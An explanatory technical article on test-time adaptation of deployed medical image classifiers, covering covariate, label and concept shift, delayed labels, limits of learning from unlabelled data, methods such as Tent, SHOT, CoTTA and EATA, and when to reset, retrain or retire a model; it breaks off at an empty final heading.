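# Test-time adaptation of deployed models and when to retire and retrain them

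## Why deployed models go out of date, and what can be done about it

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on past examples, test it on further examples of the same sort, and release it with its parameters (the numbers that training sets) fixed. The test results hold as long as new data resemble the old. But hospitals replace scanners, populations change and doctors redefine diseases, and an unchanged model can start to make more mistakes. One response is test-time adaptation, which updates the model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives and without their correct answers.

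*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems that were left unchanged after release in one large healthcare organisation. None consistently maintained its validated performance. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, often worsened before the ability to rank patients by risk did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patient population. However, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, describes models of hospital mortality in Maryland that stayed useful for more than a year after training before gradually declining.

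### A clinic that replaces its scanner

Suppose a breast-screening clinic uses an image classifier that gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. The developers trained and validated this version, the source model, on images from scanner A, but the clinic then installs scanner B.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, simulated a change of scanner. They set a classifier's threshold on images from a Hologic scanner and then ran it on images from other makers' machines. On an IMS Giotto scanner, the model still ranked cancers above healthy cases, but its scores had shifted, so the threshold was no longer right. Realigning the scores with the Hologic ones raised Youden's index (the share of cancers flagged,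 plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. The harm varied by scanner. On Siemens and GE scanners, the same correction barely changed the index, although the balance between missed cancers and needless recalls had shifted there too.

The same problem appears in live use. In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at two British screening services, using a threshold chosen on 2016 data (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

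Some notation makes "worse" precise. Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct answer. The source distribution $P_0$ describes the pairs $(x, y)$ behind the training and validation data, and the test distribution $P_k$ describes the pairs that arrive in time step $k$, say the $k$-th week of use. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. A loss $\ell$ scores a single prediction. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model $p$ is its expected loss on a given distribution,

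$$R_k(p) = \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell(p(x), y)],$$

which for the 0–1 loss is just the error rate. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, also use the running risk, the average of $R_1$ to $R_t$ over all time steps since deployment. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of images from scanner A and 9% from scanner B. After twenty weeks on A and five on B, the running risk is 5.8%, although the current risk is 9%.

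A screening clinic needs a loss that penalises a missed cancer more than a needless recall. In the older British data that Kelly and colleagues analysed, 1.7% of women had a cancer that was found within 39 months, so a model that cleared everybody would have had an error rate of only 1.7%.

### Three kinds of shift

The probability of an image $x$ paired with an answer $y$ can be written as a product in two ways. The first is $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the image times the probability of the answer given that image. The second is $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, how common the answer is times how likely the image is among cases with that answer. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The definitions below follow Guan and colleagues and, for the first two, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*.

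- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the relation between input and correct answer does not. $P(x)$ moves and $P(y \mid x)$ stays. Scanner B is the usual sort of example: the pictures look different, and the same tissue is still cancer.
- Label shift: the proportions of the classes change, but each class looks as before. $P(y)$ moves and $P(x \mid y)$ stays. The clinic begins to invite women at higher risk, and cancers rise from eight in a thousand to twenty.
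- Concept shift: the correct answer for the same input changes. $P(y \mid x)$ moves. A new guideline counts as positive a type of early lesion that the clinic used to leave alone.

Real shifts are often mixtures, and their causes can be hard to tell apart. Say the recall rate doubles in the month after scanner B arrives. Either the model scores the new images too high or cancer has become more common. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the two causes can change a model's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. A correction meant for changed prevalence can badly damage calibration if the scanner was the cause. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because the score realignment in the scanner experiment assumes that the share of cancers has stayed roughly constant.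 If cancers had doubled, it would lower the scores until the recall rate looked normal again.

### Why the correct answers come late

The clinic could settle most of this by comparing predictions with diagnoses, but the diagnoses are not available when the model scores an image. If the clinic recalls the woman, a biopsy may show within weeks whether she has cancer. Otherwise, the clinic has to wait until symptoms appear or until her next screening, which in Britain is three years later, so Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up. Of the 2,001 cancers in their data, the original screening had found only 876. The AI system's sensitivity was 0.913 for those 876 cancers, but 0.541 for all 2,001. An operator who uses only the diagnoses that arrive quickly will therefore overestimate the model's sensitivity.

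Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) write in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that outcomes can take days, weeks or months to appear, and that paying experts to label images regularly can cost too much. They add that software that extracts labels from clinical notes can also make errors when the patient population changes.

Unlabelled images, by contrast, come in every day. For the score realignment, images of 500 women from the new scanner (four each) were enough, and many screening sites see that many women within days. Test-time adaptation is attractive mainly because inputs are plentiful and labels are scarce. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) compares it with two older approaches. Domain generalisation tries to make a model robust during training, before anyone has seen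 the new data. Conventional domain adaptation uses the new inputs but also needs the labelled source data, which privacy rules may forbid a hospital to share. Test-time adaptation can work with only the trained model and the incoming inputs. Instead of labels, it uses an objective such as entropy minimisation, which adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident.

Test-time adaptation can extend a model's useful life, but Schirmer and colleagues call it "only a temporary solution" because the model may eventually degrade until someone has to take it offline and retrain it.

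### What the operator can do

The person responsible for the classifier has six options, listed here roughly from cheapest to dearest.

| Option | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | Nothing | No data to run; labels to confirm that it is still good enough |
| Adapt it | Some parameters, or the mapping from scores to decisions | Incoming unlabelled inputs; for some methods, source data or statistics too |
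| Reset it | Adapted parameters return, wholly or partly, to their source values | A stored copy of the source model |
| Fall back | A person or another system answers instead | Staff or a second system on standby |
| Retrain it | A new version with newly trained parameters | Newer, usually labelled, data, and separate labelled data for testing |
| Retire it | The version leaves service for good | A tested replacement, or a decision to work without one |

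Leaving the model unchanged is reasonable more often than it may seem, because many shifts in the data do little harm. When a model is adapted, it is useful to keep an unchanged copy running beside it, because the operator cannot tell whether adaptation is helping without comparing the two.

Adaptation methods differ in how much of the model they change. Some only realign the model's scores and leave the network unchanged, while others update part or all of the network after every batch of images. Some also need the source data as a reference. Methods that don't need this data suit purchased models and private data, but Niu and colleagues note that they are harder to keep stable. An adapted model trains partly on its own wrong predictions, and in the worst case it collapses and predicts only a few classes.

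A reset undoes that damage by restoring the source model, but the clinic still uses scanner B, and the source model may perform poorly on that scanner's images. An operator can reset after every image, at set intervals, or only when something goes wrong. Frequent resets stop errors from spreading but also discard anything useful the model had learned.

Falling back on human readers takes more labour. In a British workflow where the AI system replaces the second of two human readers, Kelly and colleagues found that a human second reader must stay available because the system cannot process every case. Having a human do the second reading in all cases would add roughly one human reading per woman. Hospitals do sometimes switch models off. Guan and colleagues cite the University of Michigan Hospital, which deactivated a sepsis-alerting model in April 2020 after changes in its patients set off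 spurious alerts. A fallback can also cover only part of the work. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial system on three machines in a Swiss programme. With one threshold for all three, it flagged 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips. A separate threshold raised the Philips figure only to 77.1%, and the team suggests withdrawing the AI from some devices. The Philips figures rest on 35 cancers. The team also chose the thresholds on the same cases it used to test them, so the benefit of the separate threshold is, if anything, probably overstated.

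Retraining produces a new version, which has to be tested before it replaces the old one. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends looking for the cause of the decline first, then repeating every pre-deployment test on the refined model. With less work, an operator who has some labels can recalibrate the model, which corrects the predicted probabilities and leaves the rest of the model alone. Guan and colleagues report comparisons in which recalibration often did as well as more elaborate updates, and full retraining was necessary only after major shifts.

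Retirement is permanent, even if the clinic has not trained a successor. A fallback only suspends the model, which can return to use after an investigation.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

The main difficulty is deciding when to move down that list. If the clinic stops the classifier too early, it pays for labels, training and validation to replace a model that was still good enough. If it stops too late, women get wrong results in the meantime. Stopping too late is harder to notice, because a missed cancer looks like a correct all-clear on the day, whereas needless retraining shows up in the budget. Schirmer and colleagues similarly note that adaptation often fails silently. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a 2026 review, reports that many institutions deploy AI without sustainable monitoring.

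Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms (alarms raised although the risk is within the limit), but it lengthens the detection delay, the time between a real breach and the alarm. This trade-off is harder when outcomes are rare. In the live British trial, screening found cancer in 0.79% of women, so a clinic that screens 250 women a week would find about two cancers a week. If the classifier's sensitivity to such cancers fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss about one more cancer every five weeks, which is less than the normal variation due to chance.

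### Has the data changed, is the model worse, would a new one be better?

People debating whether to stop a model often treat these three questions as one. Each requires different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Data can change without harming a model's performance. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that compared images and model outputs picked up the first wave after some delay, while the classifier's average performance across 14 findings stayed about the same. That average could still hide a problem with a single finding, and the classifier had no category for the new disease.

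*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper demonstration that a statistically sound alarm about the data can occur without any change in the predictions. The last layer of the paper's chest X-ray classifiers computes its outputs as $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is a list of 1,024 internal features. The researchers altered $h$ only in directions that $W$ multiplies to zero, so every output stayed the same up to rounding error. In all six tests, a monitor on the internal features raised an alarm and a monitor on the outputs did not. The alteration is artificial, and no hospital will encounter it in that pure form.

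Whether the model has become worse depends on the loss used to calculate its risk. Guan and colleagues describe seven models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, continued to rank patients about as well as before while their predicted probabilities drifted away from the true rates. This drift would matter little to a doctor who only wants to know which patients to see first, but it would mislead one who treats everyone above a 10% predicted risk. A model can also become worse with no change in its inputs, as in the new guideline example.

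Even a proven decline does not show that retraining would help. If scanner B produces noisier images, some cancers may be invisible in them, and a model trained on a million such images would miss those cancers too. Retraining can also help when there has been no decline. If scanner B shows finer detail, the old model may do as well as ever, but a new one would do better. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) counts a prediction task as having shifted only if a model trained on historical data is no longer the best available for it, and applies that test to 1,010 tasks drawn from insurance records for 2015 to 2020. The clinic could do the same by running the old model and a candidate replacement on the same labelled cases from scanner B, though the labels for those cases take the longest to arrive.

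## Judging whether unlabelled data can repair the shift

Before the clinic uses unlabelled images from scanner B to update its classifier, someone has to judge whether they contain enough information to improve it. Without some assumption about the kind of shift, they don't, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose the clinic runs the classifier on 1,000 images from scanner B and 900 of its predictions are right, an accuracy of 90%. Now suppose the images were identical, but the correct answer was different for 200 of the 900 images it had classified correctly. The model would make the same 1,000 predictions, but only 700 would be right, and its accuracy would be 70%.

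Any method that estimates accuracy from the images alone must return the same number in both worlds. If it returns 80%, it is off by 10 points in each. For any estimate $e$, the two errors $|e-90|$ and $|e-70|$ add up to at least 20 points, so at least one error is 10 points or more. More images would not help if they are also the same in both worlds.

Adaptation has the same problem, because a method that uses only the images produces the same adapted model in both worlds. Each of the 200 disputed images has two possible answers, each right in exactly one world. The adapted model therefore makes 200 mistakes on these images across the two worlds, and at least 100 in one of them. Any change to these predictions that reduces mistakes in the second world adds mistakes in the first.

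Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). In one of their constructions, the inputs are points on a line. The labelled source data are the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0. The new inputs are the even-numbered points, which can be arbitrarily close to the odd ones, and their answers are either all 0 or all 1. A learner's error rates in these two cases always add up to 1, so in one of them it has at least an even chance of getting half or more of its answers wrong. The construction satisfies the definition of covariate shift, because no point occurs in both sets and so no point changes its answer.

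Earlier theory had shown that adaptation succeeds when the old and new inputs are similar and some single classifier of the type in use does well on both. An operator can check the first condition with unlabelled data, but checking the second requires labels.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the matching result for estimating accuracy. For an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the source data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together uniquely determine $P(y \mid x)$. Every estimator therefore relies on some assumption about the shift. This includes their own method, which does well on many benchmarks.

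In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) apply the argument to the choice between adapting a model and leaving it alone. In their example, the inputs have the same distribution in two worlds, but adapting cuts the risk from 0.56 to 0.25 in one and raises it from 0.21 to 0.53 in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule that chooses from the inputs alone is wrong half the time on average.

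### Covariate shift

Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs show directly what has changed, namely $P(x)$. If $P(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same, the operator can estimate the new risk from old labelled data by giving more weight to the kinds of image that have become more common:

$$R_k(p) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\!\left[\frac{P_k(x)}{P_0(x)}\,\ell(p(x), y)\right].$$

Suppose 20% of scanner A's images were grainy, and the model erred on 15% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 7%. If 60% of the new images are grainy in the same way, the expected error rate is 11%. This estimate works only if every kind of new image also occurred in the source data. If images from a new scanner look like nothing from the old one, there are no old errors to reweight.

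Most adaptation methods instead assume that the model's predictions on the new images are still good enough to learn from, so that making them more confident also tends to make them more accurate. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state this as a condition that a step that lowers the label-free loss the method minimises must also lower the true loss, up to some error. They measure success against the model with the lowest label-free loss within a limited distance of the source model. That model may still be some way from the one with the lowest true loss, and more unlabelled data will not close the gap.

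Adapting a model on unlabelled data often works. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) adapted image classifiers by entropy minimisation and by pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions as if they were correct. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, pseudo-labelling cut a standard network's error score from 76.7 to 50.5, on a scale where an older network scores 100. Adaptation also helped on a medical benchmark whose training and test images came from different hospitals, which is close to the clinic's situation. It failed on two benchmarks that mixed many domains.

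Adaptation could also do serious damage, raising the strongest model's error rate on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. The researchers suspect that the model's predictions there were too poor to learn from. This can't be the whole explanation, because two weaker models started with error rates of 88% and 90% on the same images and improved by about five percentage points.

When the shift is small, leaving the model unchanged can be better than adapting it. Jhawar and Wang show this with a classifier that gives each image a single score. The two classes are equally common, and their scores centre on −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is 0. A new scanner adds a constant $\delta$ to every score, and adaptation moves the threshold to the average of $n$ new scores. That average has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}/\sqrt{n} \approx 2.24/\sqrt{n}$, so moving the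 threshold helps only if $\delta$ is larger than roughly 0.22 for 100 images or 0.07 for 1,000.

### Label shift

Unlabelled inputs can reveal new class proportions if the inputs in each class still look as they did in training. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. The model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January.

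To get from flags to cases, suppose that on the source data the model flagged 80% of patients with pneumonia and 0.02% of the others. If $\pi$ is the new share of patients with pneumonia, the flagged share should be

$$0.05 = 0.8\,\pi + 0.0002\,(1-\pi),$$

which gives $\pi \approx 6.2\%$. With more than two classes, the same step means inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. Lipton and colleagues need three assumptions for this. Each class must look as before, the training data must contain every class that now occurs, and the matrix must be invertible, which fails if the model cannot tell two classes apart.

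The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. If the January change were covariate shift instead, the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia would stay at about 80%, and the same 500 flags among 10,000 patients would lead to a quite different conclusion.

| Among 10,000 patients | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Have pneumonia | 623 | 402 |
| Have pneumonia, not flagged | 125 | 2 |
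| Flagged without pneumonia | 2 | 100 |

Under label shift, the model misses a fifth of the cases, so the hospital should lower the threshold. Under covariate shift, it misses almost none, and a lower threshold would mainly add false positives. Examining the whole images instead of the flags may not reveal which shift occurred. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which both explanations fit the full input distribution but imply different error rates for the model.

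An operator who has the new proportions can correct the scores with Bayes' rule, multiplying each patient's odds of disease by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. Here that ratio is about 66, so a calibrated 1% probability in August becomes 40% in January. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) extends the estimation of class proportions to continuous streams. But estimating the proportions seems to be easier than adjusting a classifier to them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better estimates than earlier methods, but describes current ways of making that adjustment as ineffective and not robust. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), removing the effect of the source proportions improved accuracy when the proportions had shifted but reduced it when they had not.

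Score realignment and other adaptation methods designed for covariate shift can do harm under label shift. In Jhawar and Wang's model, suppose that the scanner has not changed but 75% of cases are now positive. The average score rises from 0 to 1, so realignment moves the threshold up to 1, although the best threshold is now below 0 because positive cases are more common. The move raises the error rate from 2.3% to 11.9%. If a new scanner had instead added 1 to every score, the same move would have cut the error rate from 8.0% to 2.3%. The average score is the same in both cases, although in this example the full distribution of scores differs and could be used to tell them apart.

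Entropy minimisation has a related weakness. A model trained mostly on a few common classes tends to predict those classes, and entropy minimisation makes it more confident in those predictions. Park, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, found that most of the adaptation methods they tested fell below the source model when label shift was severe. Their remedy estimates the class proportions from a running average of the model's predictions and uses the estimate to adjust the last layer. The estimate can therefore inherit the model's bias.

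### Concept shift

Concept shift may not change the inputs at all, as with the clinic's new guideline on early lesions. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that no method using only unlabelled images can determine which labelling rule applies. Entropy minimisation would, if anything, make the classifier more confident in the old definition. The paper adds that its result does not rule out detecting the shift with other information. Here, the text of the guideline would be enough to detect it. Correcting the model still requires new labels, or old cases relabelled under the new rule.

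### When even true labels do not rescue the update

Adaptation can fail because the method learns from the wrong inputs, or because learning from the right ones does not help with the task. Mao, Zhu and colleagues separated these causes in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (November 2026), a study of anomaly detection in sensor data from water plants, servers, spacecraft and other systems. Their detector is a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and gives higher anomaly scores to readings it reproduces less accurately. When normal operation changes, a frozen detector may flag harmless readings, so adaptation trains the network to reproduce the incoming data. That data also contains real anomalies, and a network that learns to reproduce them will stop flagging them.

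The team compared a frozen detector with two adapted ones. The practical version learned from readings whose anomaly score was below a fixed cut-off. The label-informed version differed only in learning from all readings that the benchmark's labels marked as normal. Nine benchmark families, four optimiser configurations and five random seeds gave 180 settings. The team counted a gain as clear if the area under the precision–recall curve rose by more than half a point. This area measures how well the scores rank anomalies above normal readings.

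| Which updates clearly beat the frozen detector | Settings |
|---|---|
| Both | 27 |
| Label-informed only | 63 |
| Practical only | 0 |
| Neither | 90 |

In the 63 settings where only the label-informed update helped, the update rule could improve the detector, so the choice of readings was probably why updating without labels failed. A better selection rule might recover some of that gain without labels. A smaller test with 45 settings used a selector and update module modelled on a recent method called CANDI. Removing the true anomalies from the selected data rescued one setting, whereas updating on every stretch of wholly normal data rescued 18. The selector may therefore have failed more by leaving out useful normal readings than by letting anomalies in.

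In the 90 settings where neither update helped, better guesses about which readings are normal are unlikely to be enough, because the detector already had the benchmark's labels and the problem is the update itself. The label-informed updates reduced reconstruction error on the normal readings they used in all 180 settings, as intended, but detection got worse in 75 of them. Detection depends on anomalies scoring higher than normal readings, and a network that gets better at reproducing normal readings can also get better at reproducing anomalies. This happened on Daphnet, a set of movement data from Parkinson's patients, where detection fell by 8.8 points on average. On PUMP, a water-treatment dataset, the updates mainly lowered the scores of normal readings that had looked suspicious, and detection rose by 32.8 points.

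This limit applies to this way of adapting, and a different loss or update rule might do better. Mao and colleagues note that their label-informed version is not an upper bound and that they have not identified what went wrong in the 90 settings. Some of those settings hardly changed. The proportions are also uncertain because the 180 settings come from only nine benchmark families. The 95% interval for the share where neither update helped runs from 19% to 81%. With two other network designs, that share was between 55% and 81%.

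### A check before deployment

Unlabelled data cannot show which kind of shift has occurred, so the operator needs other evidence. Much of it can come from past shifts for which labels have since arrived.

1. **Replay past shifts.** The clinic takes an earlier change, such as its previous scanner replacement, and feeds the images from that period to the model in their original order, with adaptation switched on. It should choose the learning rate and other settings on one shift and test them on another. Rusak and colleagues did this by tuning on four kinds of image damage and testing on fifteen others. Simulated shifts can fill gaps, but success with artificial blur is weak evidence about a new scanner.

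2. **Compare the frozen and adapted models on the same labelled cases.** Only cases where the two disagree affect the result. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 1,000 cases, and the adapted model is right on 28 of those. Its accuracy is 1.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.8. In screening, 1,000 women include only about eight cancers, so the clinic should add known cancers to the comparison set and report missed cancers separately. It should not add them to the stream that the model adapts to, because that would create a label shift of its own.

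3. **Vary the order of arrival.** Jhawar and Wang took fixed sets of images from two public benchmarks and found that changing how the images arrived could change which option was best, including whether to adapt at all. The clinic should try the original order, a shuffled one, and one that groups similar cases, because prediction biases can build up when a few classes dominate the stream, as *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes. Similar neighbours also carry less information. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, if the dependence between images falls to a quarter with each step along the stream, a batch of 100 may be worth only 20 independent images.

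4. **Ask domain experts what has changed.** Ben-David and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind adaptation should be ones that a domain expert can judge. A radiologist can say whether the same image would get the same diagnosis as last year, and the people who send the invitations know whether they are now inviting women at higher risk. If the diagnosis would differ, a good result in the replay no longer counts for much, and the clinic should collect new labels before it changes the model.

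## Choosing what to adapt and how

If past shifts suggest that adaptation can help, the clinic has to choose which part of the model to change, what signal to base the change on, and how much data to use at once. Liang and colleagues distinguish methods that adapt to each batch of inputs separately, methods that keep learning from a stream, and methods that go through a whole unlabelled dataset several times before predicting anything.

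Most of the experiments below use photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The main benchmarks of this kind are ImageNet-C, with 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C, with ten.

### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which put the network's internal features on a common scale. Each layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from a feature $x$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

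$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. If scanner B makes every image brighter, those values no longer fit. The simplest kind of adaptation calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the incoming batch instead and leaves the learned parameters unchanged. It assumes that any shift in these values comes from the scanner, not from an unusual mix of patients.

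Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, found that replacing only the source batch normalisation statistics with those of the test inputs cut a classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 43.5% to 20.4%. The same change harmed a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, lowering the overlap between predicted and true regions from 56.7% to 52.0%. That network has only one batch normalisation layer, and its other normalisation layers calculate their statistics from each input separately, so they hold no source statistics to replace. An operator should therefore check which kind of normalisation the model uses.

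### Making predictions more confident

Tent, the method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, adds a training step. It recomputes the statistics and then adjusts the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to reduce the entropy of the predictions. For predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ over $C$ classes, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c.$$

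The entropy of a prediction is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. The method assumes that confident predictions are right more often, and this was true on the damaged photographs.

Suppose an update changes the predicted class probabilities for one image from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

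| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Log loss if the first class is correct | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Log loss if the second class is correct | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Log loss if the third class is correct | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The update is the same in all three cases because the entropy formula doesn't include the correct answer. The possible harm is larger than the possible gain. If the third class is correct for 10% of such images, the update lowers the average log loss only if the first class is correct for more than about 65%. A well-calibrated model, for which the first class would be correct 60% of the time, would get slightly worse.

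The predicted class for this image stays the same, so any gain in accuracy comes from other images, which pass through the same scales and shifts. By default, Tent predicts before it updates, so an update affects only later batches.

On ImageNet-C, Tent reached an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing statistics alone. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

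### Learning from pseudo-labels

Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, give the example of an image from the second of five classes with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which entropy minimisation may push towards certainty in the first class. Their method, SHOT, uses the other new images to find a better label:

1. It averages the images' features for each class, weighting every image by its predicted probability of belonging to that class.
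2. It gives each image the class with the nearest average, then recalculates the averages and labels once.
3. It trains the feature extractor, which is everything before the final classifier, to predict these pseudo-labels. Two further loss terms favour confident predictions and an even spread of predictions over the classes.

SHOT assumes that new images of the same class still lie close together, even if the old class boundaries are in the wrong place. On Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects in different visual styles, it raised the best average accuracy from 67.6% to 71.8%. The published version needs the whole set of new images, so the clinic would have to collect images from scanner B before adapting.

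The even spread is a poor assumption for screening because cancer is rare. With two classes, that loss term is lowest when the average predicted probability of cancer is 50%. The clinic would have to replace this target with a realistic proportion or drop the term.

### Following a slowly moving teacher

To limit the effect of recent mistakes, CoTTA, the method proposed by Wang, Fink and colleagues, keeps two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, which both start as the source model. For each batch:

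1. The teacher predicts. If the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered versions of it.
2. A training step moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$, by the rule $\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\theta' + (1-\alpha)\theta$ with $\alpha$ close to 1.
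4. A random 1% of the student's weights return to their source values.

CoTTA can update every weight in the network, but it limits drift by restoring each weight to its source value once every 100 steps on average. When the 15 kinds of image damage in CIFAR-10-C followed one another, Tent had an error rate of 20.7%. Using the teacher lowered the error rate to 18.3%, adding averaging over altered images lowered it to 17.4%, and adding weight restoration lowered it to 16.2%. A later variant, RMT, also keeps unreliable images from influencing the teacher, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026).

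The alterations must not change the correct answer. CoTTA's alterations include blurring, which is harmless for a photograph of a truck but could hide tiny calcium deposits that may be a sign of breast cancer.

### Leaving out unreliable images

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA, which keeps Tent's entropy loss but learns from fewer images. It uses an image only if the entropy of its prediction is below $0.4 \ln C$ and the prediction differs enough from a running average of earlier predictions. With heavy noise, the entropy limit cut the error rate from 71.6% to 65.7%, and both filters cut it to 65.0% while using 19,121 of 50,000 images. EATA also penalises changes to parameters that matter for source-like images, and it identifies those parameters from about 2,000 unlabelled examples.

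SAR, described in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also applies the entropy limit, but it first moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises entropy and then calculates the update from there. This favours parameter values around which small changes make little difference. If the running average of the entropy falls suspiciously low, SAR restores the original parameters. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which adds constraints on the features, reports only three such resets in all its experiments.

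Filtering depends on confident predictions being mostly right, and the published limits suit problems with many classes. With two classes, EATA's entropy limit is 0.28, so the screening classifier would learn only from images with scores below about 0.08 or above 0.92. After the first batch, the second filter would then reject nearly every all-clear, because the classifier's outputs for confident all-clears are almost identical. The clinic would need to choose new values for both limits.

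### Changing only the last layer

Some methods leave the feature extractor unchanged. According to *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), T3A (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) replaces the last layer's weights for each class with a prototype built from new images that the model has assigned to that class. This works only if the old features still separate the classes and most of the assignments are right. NEO makes a smaller change, subtracting a running average of the features before the last layer.

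These methods take little compute, but they cannot recover information that the features have lost. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) found that NEO raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.2% to 22.1% with almost no delay. Accuracy reached 31.7% with recomputed statistics and 42.9% with Tent. The score realignment that worked for the Giotto scanner changes even less than NEO does, so the clinic could reasonably try it first.

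### What each family demands

The times below come from Sreeram and colleagues, who ran batches of 64 photographs on one graphics card. Without adaptation, a batch took 39 milliseconds.

| Method | Images needed at once | Time per batch | What to restore to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | A mixed batch | 41 ms | Source statistics |
| Tent | A mixed batch, with batch normalisation | 97 ms | Statistics, scales and shifts |
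| SHOT | The whole set; a simpler version takes batches | 121 ms (simpler version) | Feature extractor |
| CoTTA | A batch, in most tests | Not timed; up to 32 extra predictions per image | Whole model |
| EATA | A batch or a window of recent images | 98 ms (without the penalty) | Statistics, scales and shifts |
| SAR | One is possible without batch normalisation | 195 ms | Scales and shifts, and any replaced statistics |
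| NEO | One | 39 ms | Running average |

Arrival order matters for any method that uses batch statistics, because the statistics of a batch of one class reflect the class more than the scanner. Filtering can also make a method sensitive to order. When Hwang and colleagues gave EATA one image at a time, its accuracy was 38.2% with the classes shuffled and 30.8% when each class arrived as a block. SAR's accuracy was 35.9% in both orders.

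Methods that train the network need much more memory, since they must store intermediate results from every layer. Tent used about 5.7 gigabytes for a batch of 64 in Niu, Wu and colleagues' tests, and EATA's penalty added only 10 megabytes. CoTTA has to store the teacher, the student and the source weights.

Computing time hardly matters for the clinic. It screens 250 women a week and takes about 1,000 images, or 16 batches, so at the speeds in the table Tent would add about one second a week. Mammograms are larger than these photographs, but even a hundredfold slowdown would be tolerable. The wait for a full batch matters more, because 64 images come from 16 women, about a third of a day's screening.

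### When late predictions lose value

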